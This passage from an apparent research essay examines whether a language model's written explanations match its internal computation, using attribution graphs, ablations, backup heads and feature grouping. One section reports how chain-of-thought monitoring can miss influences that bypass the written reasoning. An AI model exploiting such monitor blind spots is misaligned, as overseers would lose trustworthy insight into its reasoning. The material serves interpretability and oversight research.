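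In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, which join with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Both are needed because the answer must be a capital and must be in Texas. But the graph also has direct positive edges from Dallas features to Austin features, which skip Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut.

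Suppose Haiku had explained its answer with "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin." To judge whether this sentence matches Haiku's internal computation, we would want to know what each route does on its own, which the published interventions show only in part.

When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital stayed largely the same, and the model named other state capitals. Both routes start from Dallas, so this result can't distinguish between them. The changed output does show that "Austin" depends on "Dallas". Confirming "Dallas → Texas" and "Texas → Austin" separately would not establish this because, as Mueller points out, dependence doesn't always carry along a chain. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the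 hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the route through Texas with a swap experiment. They took features for California from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", California's capital, even though the Dallas features were still there to feed the shortcut.

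This is good evidence that the model uses its representation of the state and that this route can outweigh the shortcut. It doesn't show what the shortcut would do alone. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and some replacements that were not US states needed stronger activation. Strongly activating features that lead to Sacramento could override a shortcut that would have produced Austin on its own.

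A cleaner test of the shortcut would set the Texas features to zero without substituting other features. Inhibiting them with negative activations may actively lower the probability of "Austin", so the answer might change even if it would have stayed the same with the features at zero.

### Three measures of the same route

Imagine that someone has run the cleaner tests and obtained these probabilities. The numbers are invented.

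| Condition | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Both routes intact | 96% |
| Texas route removed | 93% |
| Shortcut removed | 88% |
| Both removed | 6% |

Removing the Texas route causes a drop of 3 percentage points, and removing the shortcut causes a drop of 8. Removing both causes a drop of 90 points, far more than the 11 points from adding the separate effects. Someone who removed only one route at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

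Shapley values divide the 90 points between the routes. They average what a route adds over every order in which one could switch the routes on. Writing $v$ for the probability of "Austin" with the listed routes intact, $T$ for the Texas route and $D$ for the direct one, the Texas route gets

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(v(T) - v(\varnothing)\right) + \left(v(T,D) - v(D)\right)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(88-6) + (96-93)\right] = 42.5$$

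and the shortcut gets the other 47.5. With only two routes, Shapley values and single removals always agree on which is larger, since the gap between the routes is $v(T) - v(D)$ either way. The gap here is 5 points in favour of the shortcut. But single removal makes the shortcut look nearly three times as important as the Texas route, while the Shapley values make them almost equal.

The order itself can change when the comparison includes another group of features. For example, removing features that respond to the word "Fact" might lower the probability by 5 points in each of the four conditions.

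| Part of the graph | Removed alone | Largest effect when removed with one other part | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas route | 3 | 90 | 42.5 |
| Shortcut | 8 | 90 | 47.5 |
| "Fact" features | 5 | 13 | 5 |

The Texas route ranks last by single removal, ties for first by joint removal and ranks second by Shapley value. A researcher who used only single removal would rank this route, which the rationale describes, below a group of features unrelated to geography.

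Shapley values have a limitation too, since they can be the same whether two routes are redundant or must combine. If the two routes had to combine, so that losing either one left "Austin" at 6%, each would get a Shapley value of 45. Each would also get 45 if either route were fully sufficient, so that losing just one changed nothing. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects, which is 180 points, twice the joint effect, when the routes must combine and zero when they are fully redundant.

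The comparison between single and joint removals also depends on the scale. Because probabilities can't go above 100%, two routes whose effects simply add may look redundant. Suppose the probability of "Austin" is 6% without either route, and each route raises its log-odds by 4. One route brings the probability to about 78%, and both bring it to 99.5%. Removing either route then lowers the probability by about 22 points, and removing both lowers it by 93 or 94. On the log-odds scale, the effects are 4, 4 and 8, so they add exactly. Measurements in logits or log-odds therefore make a safer test. The invented Dallas case still shows redundancy on that test, because the joint effect of 5.9 is much larger than the sum of the single effects, which are about 0.6 and 1.2.

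### Backups that start up and brakes that come off

When researchers remove part of a model and its answer stays the same, the removal itself may have caused another part to produce that answer. The classic example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the name to the output. When the researchers disable these heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name start doing so. Mueller classes these backup heads as preemption, along with the Hydra effect, a similar kind of compensation that McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023.

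Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of the backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is 2.57 logits, and disabling the three main name movers changes it by only 0.28. Disabling them together with the eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Suppose the shortcut from Dallas to Austin is a dormant backup of this kind. The model reaches its answer through Texas and writes that step down. When a researcher removes the Texas route, the shortcut becomes active and the model still answers "Austin". The removal test would then count against the written step, even though that step completely describes the original pass.

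To find dormant backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of removing a component grows once the main components are gone. For a component $u$ and a set of main components $S$, the score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits when only $u$ is removed, $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the further change when $S$ is already gone, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. An irrelevant component scores about zero, as does one that matters equally in both cases, while a dormant backup scores high. This score identifies the eight backup heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that looks only at the intact model. The score also depends on removing the right components. Sets of three other heads, chosen to do similar damage, gave an AUC of about 0.40.

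They also prove that scores from the intact model are not always enough to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. An attribution graph comes from an intact run, so it can miss backups too. This doesn't matter when judging a sentence about that run, because a component that contributed nothing is not part of the explanation. The risk is in misreading a removal experiment. In one control that reduces this risk, they removed the name movers and held the recovered backup heads at their outputs from the original run, and the preference for the right name fell sharply. Someone testing the Texas route could likewise hold any suspected backups at their original values.

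Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false and found that one or two neurons carried just over half of each model's verdict. They then changed this signal in steps, from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict, and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed. A backup that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal has fallen far enough. Instead the contributions followed a straight line,

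$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, 1 in the normal run and −1 when reversed, $\text{own}_r$ is what component $r$ contributes at the midpoint, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the latter counterweights. They respond against the signal in the normal run as well, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. What looks like a backup starting up is then closer to a brake coming off.

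Ahmad and colleagues report the same pattern in the circuit from GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law and all seven were counterweights. This fits poorly with Gong and colleagues' description of dormant heads. But the straight line holds only for signals within the normal range, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. They also chose the directions in the true-or-false task because they had readable labels, so the ratio of counterweights to other directions may not hold generally.

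*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the compensation in GPT-2 XL into parts. With ten heads disabled, the model recovered 0.97 logits, 0.51 of them from what the paper calls the backup response. This response is the net change in every component except the disabled heads and the heads known for suppressing copied words, so it could include counterweights as well as true backups. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute.

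Besides the features that promote "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature in the Dallas graph that becomes active when "Austin" is the likely next word and makes it less likely. They suspect that it regulates the model's confidence. If removing the Texas route made this feature less active, "Austin" would partly recover even if the shortcut contributed nothing. The 93% in the invented table could therefore reflect a shortcut that was already working, a backup that became active only after the removal, or weaker suppression by this feature. The original pass contained two working routes only in the first case.

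### Routes around the written text

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, information in the question can reach the answer either through that reasoning or directly. In the marble problem, the model may get 19 from the question without using the 14 it wrote. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an influence takes the direct route.

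In one study, researchers had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. Including the patient's sex, or an entry called "query on thyroxine", made the correct diagnosis more likely in some cases, but the model almost never gave either as a reason in its written reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they took reasoning the model had written when the item was missing from the record and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. They then added the item to the record, kept the reasoning and the internal state behind it fixed, and recomputed only the answer. On average, the direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for the entry on thyroxine.

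Most of the influence of the patient's sex therefore passed through the reasoning, but not necessarily through the words themselves. The researchers held the model's internal state fixed along with the text, so their experiment can't separate the two. The patient's sex could have shaped activations at the positions of the written words without changing the words much.

Redundancy also makes an item's influence harder to measure. If the reasoning already settles the diagnosis, an extra item has little room to change it, even if that item would have swayed the model by itself. Bürger and colleagues treat the total effect as a lower bound on how often an item had an influence, because an item can contribute to an answer that other evidence would have produced anyway.

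### What the sentence has to claim

We could use four rules to decide whether a route justifies the sentence that describes it. The table applies them to the invented probabilities, assuming both routes were active in the original run. It compares the sentence about Texas with an alternative that mentions only the shortcut, "Austin is the capital that goes with Dallas."

| The stated route must be | Texas sentence | Shortcut sentence |
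|---|---|---|
| necessary for the answer | fails | fails |
| sufficient for the answer | passes | passes |
| the largest contributor | fails | passes |
| active | passes | passes |

If a sentence must describe a necessary route to be faithful, neither sentence passes, because the model would still have answered "Austin" with either one of the routes removed. Yet together the two routes account for nearly all of the answer. A model with a spare route could not give a faithful explanation that mentions only one, however accurately it described that one. Adding a backup route to a model would also make its old explanations unfaithful, even if the backup never did anything.

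A test of whether a route is sufficient to produce the answer would count dormant backups, which can produce it but took no part in doing so. It would also exclude routes that produce the answer only in combination. Haiku's ones-digit path can't produce 95 alone, but "I added the ones" still describes that path accurately.

Ranking routes by contribution makes the verdict depend on small differences and on how the researcher groups the features. Here, the shortcut ranks first by 5 points out of 90. If two routes are fully redundant, each gets half the credit. If the researcher then finds that one of them is really two separate routes, each sufficient on its own, the other route's share falls from a half to a third, even though nothing about that route has changed.

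Mere activity meets only the standard of representation. The swap in Haiku shows more, since changing the state changed the answer.

A better rule is that an ordinary explanation matches the computation if the route it describes was active in the original run and contributed to the answer as described. For the Texas route, a researcher could check this by disabling the shortcut, holding suspected backups at their original values, and replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of another state. If the answer changes to that state's capital, the sentence describes a working route. By this rule, the evidence from Haiku supports "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin", but only as a description of the route it names.

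Different wording would need a different rule. "I said Austin only because Dallas is in Texas" means that the Texas step was necessary, so it is false if a shortcut alone would have produced the answer. "I said Austin mainly because Dallas is in Texas" means that the Texas step contributed most, and checking this requires a measure of contribution that the speaker and the reader would both accept. The original sentence means neither, so leaving out the shortcut makes it incomplete but not false.

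That omission can still mislead a user about what the model will do next. If the user asks it to imagine that Dallas is in Oklahoma, a model that finds the capital only by first identifying the state should answer "Oklahoma City". A model with a strong shortcut might still answer "Austin", and its explanation of the original answer would have given the user no sign of this.

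## Matching sentences to features: the level of detail

The sentence "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin" is about ten tokens long. If a model writes it before answering, each of those tokens has its own attribution graph. If the sentence explains an earlier answer, only that answer's graph matters, but it can be large. Birardi and Paulo (2025) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, routinely has between 600 and 5,000 features.

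Researchers reduce these graphs in different ways, as three versions for the same model and prompt ("The capital of the state containing Dallas is") show. Birardi and Paulo kept 1,182 features and placed 458 of them in eight supernodes. A hand-annotated version has 21 features in five supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) kept 42 features in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, using a different transcoder from Birardi and Paulo and pruning more heavily.

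To compare the sentence with any of these graphs, a researcher has to choose which tokens stand for the sentence, which features count as one unit, and how many internal steps make up one written step.

### Which tokens stand for a sentence

The token "14" can stand for "Half of 28 is 14" because it gives the value that the step states. Words that express a dependence are harder to match to features. In "Since Sara gave half away, she has 14 left", the graph for "Since" probably has more to do with grammar than with the number of marbles. If the dependence appears anywhere, it will be in the graph for "14", as paths from "28" and "half".

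A value can also span several tokens. A model that writes 402 digit by digit uses three forward passes, and it may compute the ones digit by correct addition but the hundreds digit by checking only one neighbouring column. So if a written step matches the computation for one digit, that is little evidence that it matches the computation for the others.

Some automated methods avoid this choice by merging the graphs of several tokens. But merging can distort the result, as Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found for a related problem in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. Many methods for finding circuits give every connection an importance score at each position in the input and then add up the scores. If a connection scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, its total is 0, so it ranks below a connection that scores 1 and 3. A connection that matters at only one position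 can also rank below one that matters slightly everywhere, since scores of 2 and 0 add up to less than 1.5 and 1.5.

Cancellation has a sizeable effect in practice. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John twice, once letting scores of opposite sign cancel across positions and once not. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, while lists from the same method on different samples of the data differed in only 3.9%. Haklay and colleagues studied positions in the input, but adding up graphs for the tokens of a written sentence carries the same risk.

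Their remedy is a schema, which divides every example into labelled spans of tokens. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" could be the subject, and in another example "Black Plague" would fill the same role with two words. The importance of a connection $e$ between two spans is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of examples, $f_x(e)$ contains all the token-level connections in example $x$ that run between the two spans, and $g_x(e')$ is the score of each. Circuits found in this way were as faithful as position-blind ones with far fewer connections.

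Scores can still cancel inside a span, so its boundaries matter. In the task with years, people split the first year into its first two digits and its last two. A language model that designed a schema without information about the network's computation put all four digits in one span. The resulting circuits were less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at large ones. When Haklay and colleagues also gave the model information about which tokens most influenced the network, it split the year as people had. They acknowledge that there is no gold standard for a good schema.

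For the marble problem, the spans might be the starting number, the share given away, the remainder and the number bought. With a few hundred such problems, a researcher could test whether the remainder depends on the starting number and the share. But the result would describe an average over the problems, while a rationale is about a single problem. All examples must also have their spans in the same order, so the researcher would need a second schema if the model sometimes put the purchase first.

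### Which features form a unit

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew, which researchers call feature splitting.

Feature splitting can hide a match between a sentence and a feature. Suppose a model writes "Half of 28 is 14" in one problem and "Half of 50 is 25" in another, and a feature labelled "halving" is active only in the first. A narrower feature, perhaps for halving round numbers, might play the same role in the second. Someone who looked only for the "halving" feature would wrongly conclude that the second step has no matching feature.

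Interventions can mislead for the same reason. In the acronym graph for DAG, the supernode for saying a word with A in second place contains one feature, while the supernode for an initial D contains six. Reversing the single feature barely affected the output until Ameisen and colleagues made the intervention five times as strong. They attribute this partly to the supernode's small size. A written step that corresponds to one feature may look unimportant because the researcher left out related features.

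But splitting can also create a match by chance, because having many narrow labels makes it more likely that one will resemble a phrase in the rationale. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active at each token.

In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some cases that a general feature should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. If a model wrote "Los Angeles is a U.S. city", this feature would be inactive and the step might seem unsupported, although the feature for Los Angeles could carry the same information. If the model instead wrote that it had ignored the city's country, the inactive feature would seem to support that claim.

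Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled the _6 + _9 feature as representing sums ending in 5, because of the text that tended to follow it. With that label, "The sum ends in 5" would match a feature that only represents the pair of digits, and "I combined the 6 and the 9" would match nothing. They were able to correct the mistake by plotting the feature's activity for every two-digit sum. No such plot exists for features about refusing a request or recognising a celebrity, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the labels for those features to be worse.

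Testing a feature on several related prompts helps identify what it does. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that is active on the word "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so it seemed to detect that verb. On five other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", and most strongly just before the word "capital", so they labelled it as a feature for saying "capital".

Even a correct label may cover only part of what a feature does. In the graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Ameisen and colleagues group such features if they share a facet that matters on the prompt. This is reasonable, but the label then describes the feature's presumed role on that prompt, which is part of what a comparison with the rationale is supposed to test.

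### How many internal steps make one written step

The number of steps in a graph depends on the transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, give a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses these into features in layer 1. In Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs for a capital analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output has 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

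Suppose the model explained its answer with "Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark." This explanation leaves out a long series of steps if we compare it with the per-layer graph, but little or nothing if we compare it with the cross-layer graph. Both graphs describe the same forward pass of the same model, so we can't conclude that an explanation skipped a step just because the graph has more nodes than the text has clauses.

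The seven features probably aren't seven steps in any sense a reader would care about, so a rationale that mentions Copenhagen once leaves nothing out. In many models the residual stream grows larger from layer to layer, so information from early layers fades unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders can learn a separate feature for each round of amplification, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that every per-layer dictionary may relearn a feature that persists across layers.

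Sometimes, however, a cross-layer transcoder removes a real step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

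The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. The final value $i$ is 1 only when both pairs differ.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly. In the original network, however, cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation.

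Suppose this network could explain itself and wrote, "I checked whether each pair differs, and since both do, the answer is yes." That would be true, but the cross-layer graph would contain no path from the pair checks to the answer. If the network instead wrote, "I recognised this as one of the four combinations that give yes," the explanation would match the graph but be false.

The training objective favours the shortcut because the penalty increases less when an active feature writes to another layer than when a new feature activates. In the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature's contribution depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. Two features with decoder vectors of length 1 have a total length of 2, while a single feature that writes both vectors has a length of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$.

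The shortcut is unusually easy in the toy network, which has only 16 possible inputs, because the transcoder had 32 features per layer. A language model can't store its whole behaviour in a table like that, and the evidence from real models is less direct. In a longer account on the forum LessWrong, the researchers report that a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contribution to the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer graph. A transcoder that only merged repeated features would also favour early layers, so these patterns don't establish that real steps are missing.

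One commenter suggested that faithfulness is about how well a circuit generalises to unfamiliar inputs. The researchers answered that two different methods of multiplication could give the same answers even on such inputs. The commenter replied that unfaithfulness was a concern only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers' view seems right for judging a rationale, because a rationale is supposed to report which method the model used.

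They also suggest a way to tell amplification from a real intermediate step. A layer has computed something new if it writes in a direction largely unrelated to the later feature, but is strengthening what was already there if it writes in the same direction. Going from Dallas to Texas to Austin involves a new result at each stage, while a chain of Copenhagen features doesn't have to.

A rationale skips a step if it is presented as a full account but leaves out a distinct intermediate result that the model computes and the answer depends on. None of these conditions depends on the length of the path. Before concluding that a rationale includes a step the model didn't compute, a researcher who finds the step missing from a cross-layer graph should also look for it with per-layer transcoders and test for it in the original model.

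### The freedom to find a match

Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping of features into supernodes "inherently somewhat subjective". They did not try to measure how coherent their supernodes are, and left readers to judge. They also often leave out features they consider necessary but boring, such as those that recognise a maths problem. For each intervention in the acronym study, they chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the output. These choices are sensible for generating hypotheses about a model, but riskier for grading a text that the researcher has already read.

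One of Haiku's written steps is "carried the 1". Someone who wants to find a carry could label the features for sums near 92 "tens with the carry included", which would give the written step its own box in the diagram. The label is somewhat plausible, because the tens digits alone give only 80.

Or suppose the explanation had been, "I rounded 59 up to 60, added 36 and took 1 away." The graph has a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which a reader could match to the rounding. Nobody has reported a feature for taking 1 away, but a reader intent on finding a match could assume that this step is in an error node.

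Interventions limit this freedom when a label implies a prediction. For example, the experiment that disturbed the ones digits is already evidence against a carry. A vaguer label, such as "handles the tens", implies almost no predictions, so it is easy to match and hard to refute.

### Blind labels, fixed groups and control rationales

The simplest precaution is to have someone label the graph without seeing the rationale. But annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours, and blinding requires a second person. The blind annotator may also choose a different level of detail from the rationale. If they call one group "Texas cities" and another "Texas politics", someone who has read the rationale must then decide whether the two together count as "Texas", so that decision isn't blind.

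Annotators can be completely blinded only when the explanation follows the answer. In a chain of thought, an annotator who labels the graph for "19" in the marble problem will see the written "14" among the graph's input tokens. At most, one can hide the target token and everything after it.

Another precaution is to fix the rules for grouping features in advance. Birardi and Paulo do this with four or five test prompts that resemble the original. They use fixed thresholds to sort each feature into one of four roles, such as detecting a particular word or promoting the next word, and group features with the same role and name into a supernode. The researcher can trace every role assignment to a threshold.

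*ADAG* (2026) groups features by what activates them and how they affect the output. For each pair of features, it computes the similarity of their inputs and the similarity of their effects, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two, $2ab/(a+b)$. Two features with input similarity 0.9 but opposite effects score 0, so they usually end up in different groups. This matters for rationales because a single group labelled "Austin" could otherwise contain both features that promote the answer and the late feature in Haiku that suppresses it.

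Fixed rules for grouping features are less flexible. In the acronym graph, the three features for "Digital" belong together only because the word begins with D, so a rule written for other prompts might group them differently or not at all.

Birardi and Paulo compared their groups with the hand-made ones for Dallas. They took prompts for the other 49 states, suppressed features for the original city, state or capital, amplified the corresponding features from the Dallas graph, and checked whether the model switched its answer to "Austin". It did so for 40 states with their groups and 38 with the hand-made ones. Using the same number of random features from the same layers never made the model switch.

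The random controls are good evidence that the labels pick out something real. But a swap counted as successful if any of seven combinations of features worked, and some combinations amplified features for Austin itself, which could produce "Austin" even if Texas played no part. The swaps also can't show which level of detail is right, because a grouping of 21 features did about as well as one of 458.

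A third precaution is to measure how often the same procedure matches control rationales, which are not about the computation. Suppose half of a model's rationales are faithful and the procedure matches 90% of those. Suppose also that it matches unfaithful rationales as often as it matches controls. If it matches 45% of controls, a match raises the probability that a rationale is faithful from 50% to only 67%. If it matches 5% of controls, a match raises that probability to about 95%.

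Rationales from other prompts take little work to collect but may be too easy for annotators to reject. "Oakland is in California, whose capital is Sacramento" will not match the Dallas graph because nothing in the graph represents California. An unfaithful rationale for Dallas would at least mention the right places. Better controls are rationales from prompts of the same type, with the names and numbers changed to fit, or rival explanations of the same answer, such as rounding 59 to 60. Someone has to write the rival explanations, and annotators have to grade several texts for each real rationale without knowing which one is real.

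### Language models as annotators

Automation could make these precautions affordable. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini annotate graphs of Gemma 2 2B. The model first described each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest to groups in batches, and cleaned up the result. Annotating a graph cost between 3 and 61 cents, depending on the graph's size.

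Patel and colleagues compared the results with human annotations of 15 graphs. They measured how well a language model could recognise the members of a group from its description, either by picking one feature from ten or five texts from ten. They did not count how many features the two annotations put in the same groups.

| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
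| Automated, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, all features in the pruned graph | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automated groups look better when the test uses feature descriptions, but that test favours them because GPT-5 mini formed the groups from such descriptions. When the test used the texts, people and the model did about equally well. Their similar scores don't show that they formed the same groups, since two annotators could divide a graph differently and both score well.

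Of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half were about states and half about countries. The method found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were there but the model failed to group them, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing the groups the method found made the right answer less likely.

It did badly on arithmetic. Across about 200 additions, only 12 of 1,885 group names referred to any mechanism of addition. Most named digits, plus signs or numbers to output. Such a graph is useless for deciding whether a model carried the 1 or combined an estimate with a last digit. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on features and 70% on texts. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation.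 (Some of the fault may lie with the comparison. The parallel paths come from Haiku, and Gemma, which writes sums digit by digit, may add differently.)

GPT-5 mini never received a rationale, but it did receive the prompt and the model's three most likely outputs, with instructions to choose the level of detail that best explains those outputs. Any competent language model given "Dallas" and "Austin" will infer Texas as the intermediate step. The model that wrote the rationale makes much the same inferences, so the annotation and the rationale could agree because both give the obvious explanation.

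Patel and colleagues told the annotator to take group names from the feature descriptions rather than from the prompt, which should help. A stricter test would pair a set of features with the wrong prompt. For example, the annotator could see features from the Dallas graph with a prompt about Oakland. If it reports Texas, the label comes from the features, whereas a label of California comes from what the prompt led it to expect.

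### A match that survives a change of tools

There is no single correct grouping or transcoder, so a written step counts as matching a graph if it still matches after reasonable changes to either. A new grouping is reasonable if its groups still predict what interventions do. A new transcoder is reasonable if it reproduces the model about as well as the old one and people can label most of its units.

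If Gemma wrote "Dallas is in Texas", the step would do well by this criterion, because Texas appears among the hand-made groups, among the rule-based groups (which come from a cross-layer transcoder), and in the graph that Patel and colleagues made with per-layer transcoders. "Carried the 1" does badly because it matches Haiku's graph only under a label chosen to fit.

The step "Burlington is in Vermont, whose capital is Montpelier" is harder to judge. Patel and colleagues found a group for Vermont when they used transcoders but not when they used Gemma's own neurons. The missing group would be strong evidence against the step if neurons were an equally good dictionary. But their method could place only 21.6% of the neurons in groups across the 100 prompts, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features, so it may have missed Vermont because neurons are harder to interpret.

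When two good dictionaries conflict over a step, a researcher can test the step with an interchange intervention, which swaps in another state. Without such an experiment, it is undetermined whether the step matches the computation. The experiment requires locating the state in the activations, with all the risks of a flexible alignment map, but it doesn't require either dictionary to be right.

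## Steps the graph cannot show: attention and suppressed features

An attribution graph would omit some written steps even with a perfect transcoder and sensible groups, because it leaves out two kinds of influence by design. It doesn't show why the model drew on one part of the text rather than another, or which features mattered because they were suppressed.

### Where to look and what to move

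An attention head's query-key circuit determines where it looks, and its output-value circuit determines what it moves from there. Let $x_d$ be the residual stream at the position that receives the information, and $x_s$ the residual stream at a position it might come from. Apart from a scaling factor, the head computes

$$e_{ds} = x_d^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad \alpha_{ds} = \frac{\exp(e_{ds})}{\sum_{j \le d} \exp(e_{dj})}, \qquad \text{out}_d = \sum_{s \le d} \alpha_{ds}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

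The first expression gives each position a score. The second, a softmax, turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to 1. The third adds up what the head moves from each position.

When the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum, so the contributions of different features add up. This is exact for a given prompt, as *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out for graphs made of output-value circuits and transcoders. If the weights can change, the contributions interfere with one another. For example, if a head gives three positions scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first position gets a weight of about 0.79. If something raises the second score to 2, the first weight falls to about 0.47, although nothing at the first position has changed.

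A graph with fixed attention weights shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues present this as a standard way to divide the problem in two, leaving the query-key circuits for separate study. But a feature that influences the answer only by attracting attention has no edge for that influence, so pruning can remove it even if it is important. In the graph for the acronym DAG, which completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has hardly any effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by changing where the model attends. Someone with only the graph might conclude that the word did not affect the answer.

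### Written steps about where to look

Rationales often contain steps that are mostly about attention:

- "Comparing the options, only 1945 fits."
- "As stated above, she has 14 left."
- "The second 'John' refers to the same person, so the drink went to Mary."

We can use a graph to check part of such a step. If the graph for the "14" in "As stated above, she has 14 left" has a strong edge from an earlier "14", the number probably came from there. If the strong edges come from "28" and "half" instead, the model seems to have recalculated the number, and "as stated above" is doubtful. The graph can't show how the model picked the earlier 14 out of all the numbers in the text, or how it connected the second "John" with the first.

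### Two copied answers

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew, features on the first "Sally" have direct edges to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. The graph correctly shows that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Language models have induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding what came after the current word last time. Such a head would attend to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt".

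If prompted to explain why it produced "Sally", Haiku might write that Sally is the aunt mentioned earlier, or that Sally is the only name so far. The graph fits both explanations equally well.

The other failure matters more for judging a rationale. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. The main path in the graph starts from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", and another runs directly from the letter B. Neither path shows how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

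On further investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to activate on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role. The graph did not show them because the choice depended on attention. A reader who looked for "The war ended in 1945" among the nodes might therefore decide that Haiku had guessed and made up the reason.

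The absence of such a step from the graph is therefore not evidence against it. An observation counts against a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were true, and this graph would show B being copied whether Haiku recognised the date or merely favoured middle options. The graph alone cannot establish whether "The war ended in 1945, so the answer is B" matches Haiku's computation.

### Explaining the attention pattern

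Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to both prompts with a method for explaining the attention scores. A score is a product of two residual streams. If each stream is roughly a sum of features, multiplying them out gives one term for every pair of features:

$$e_{ds} = \sum_{i,\,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

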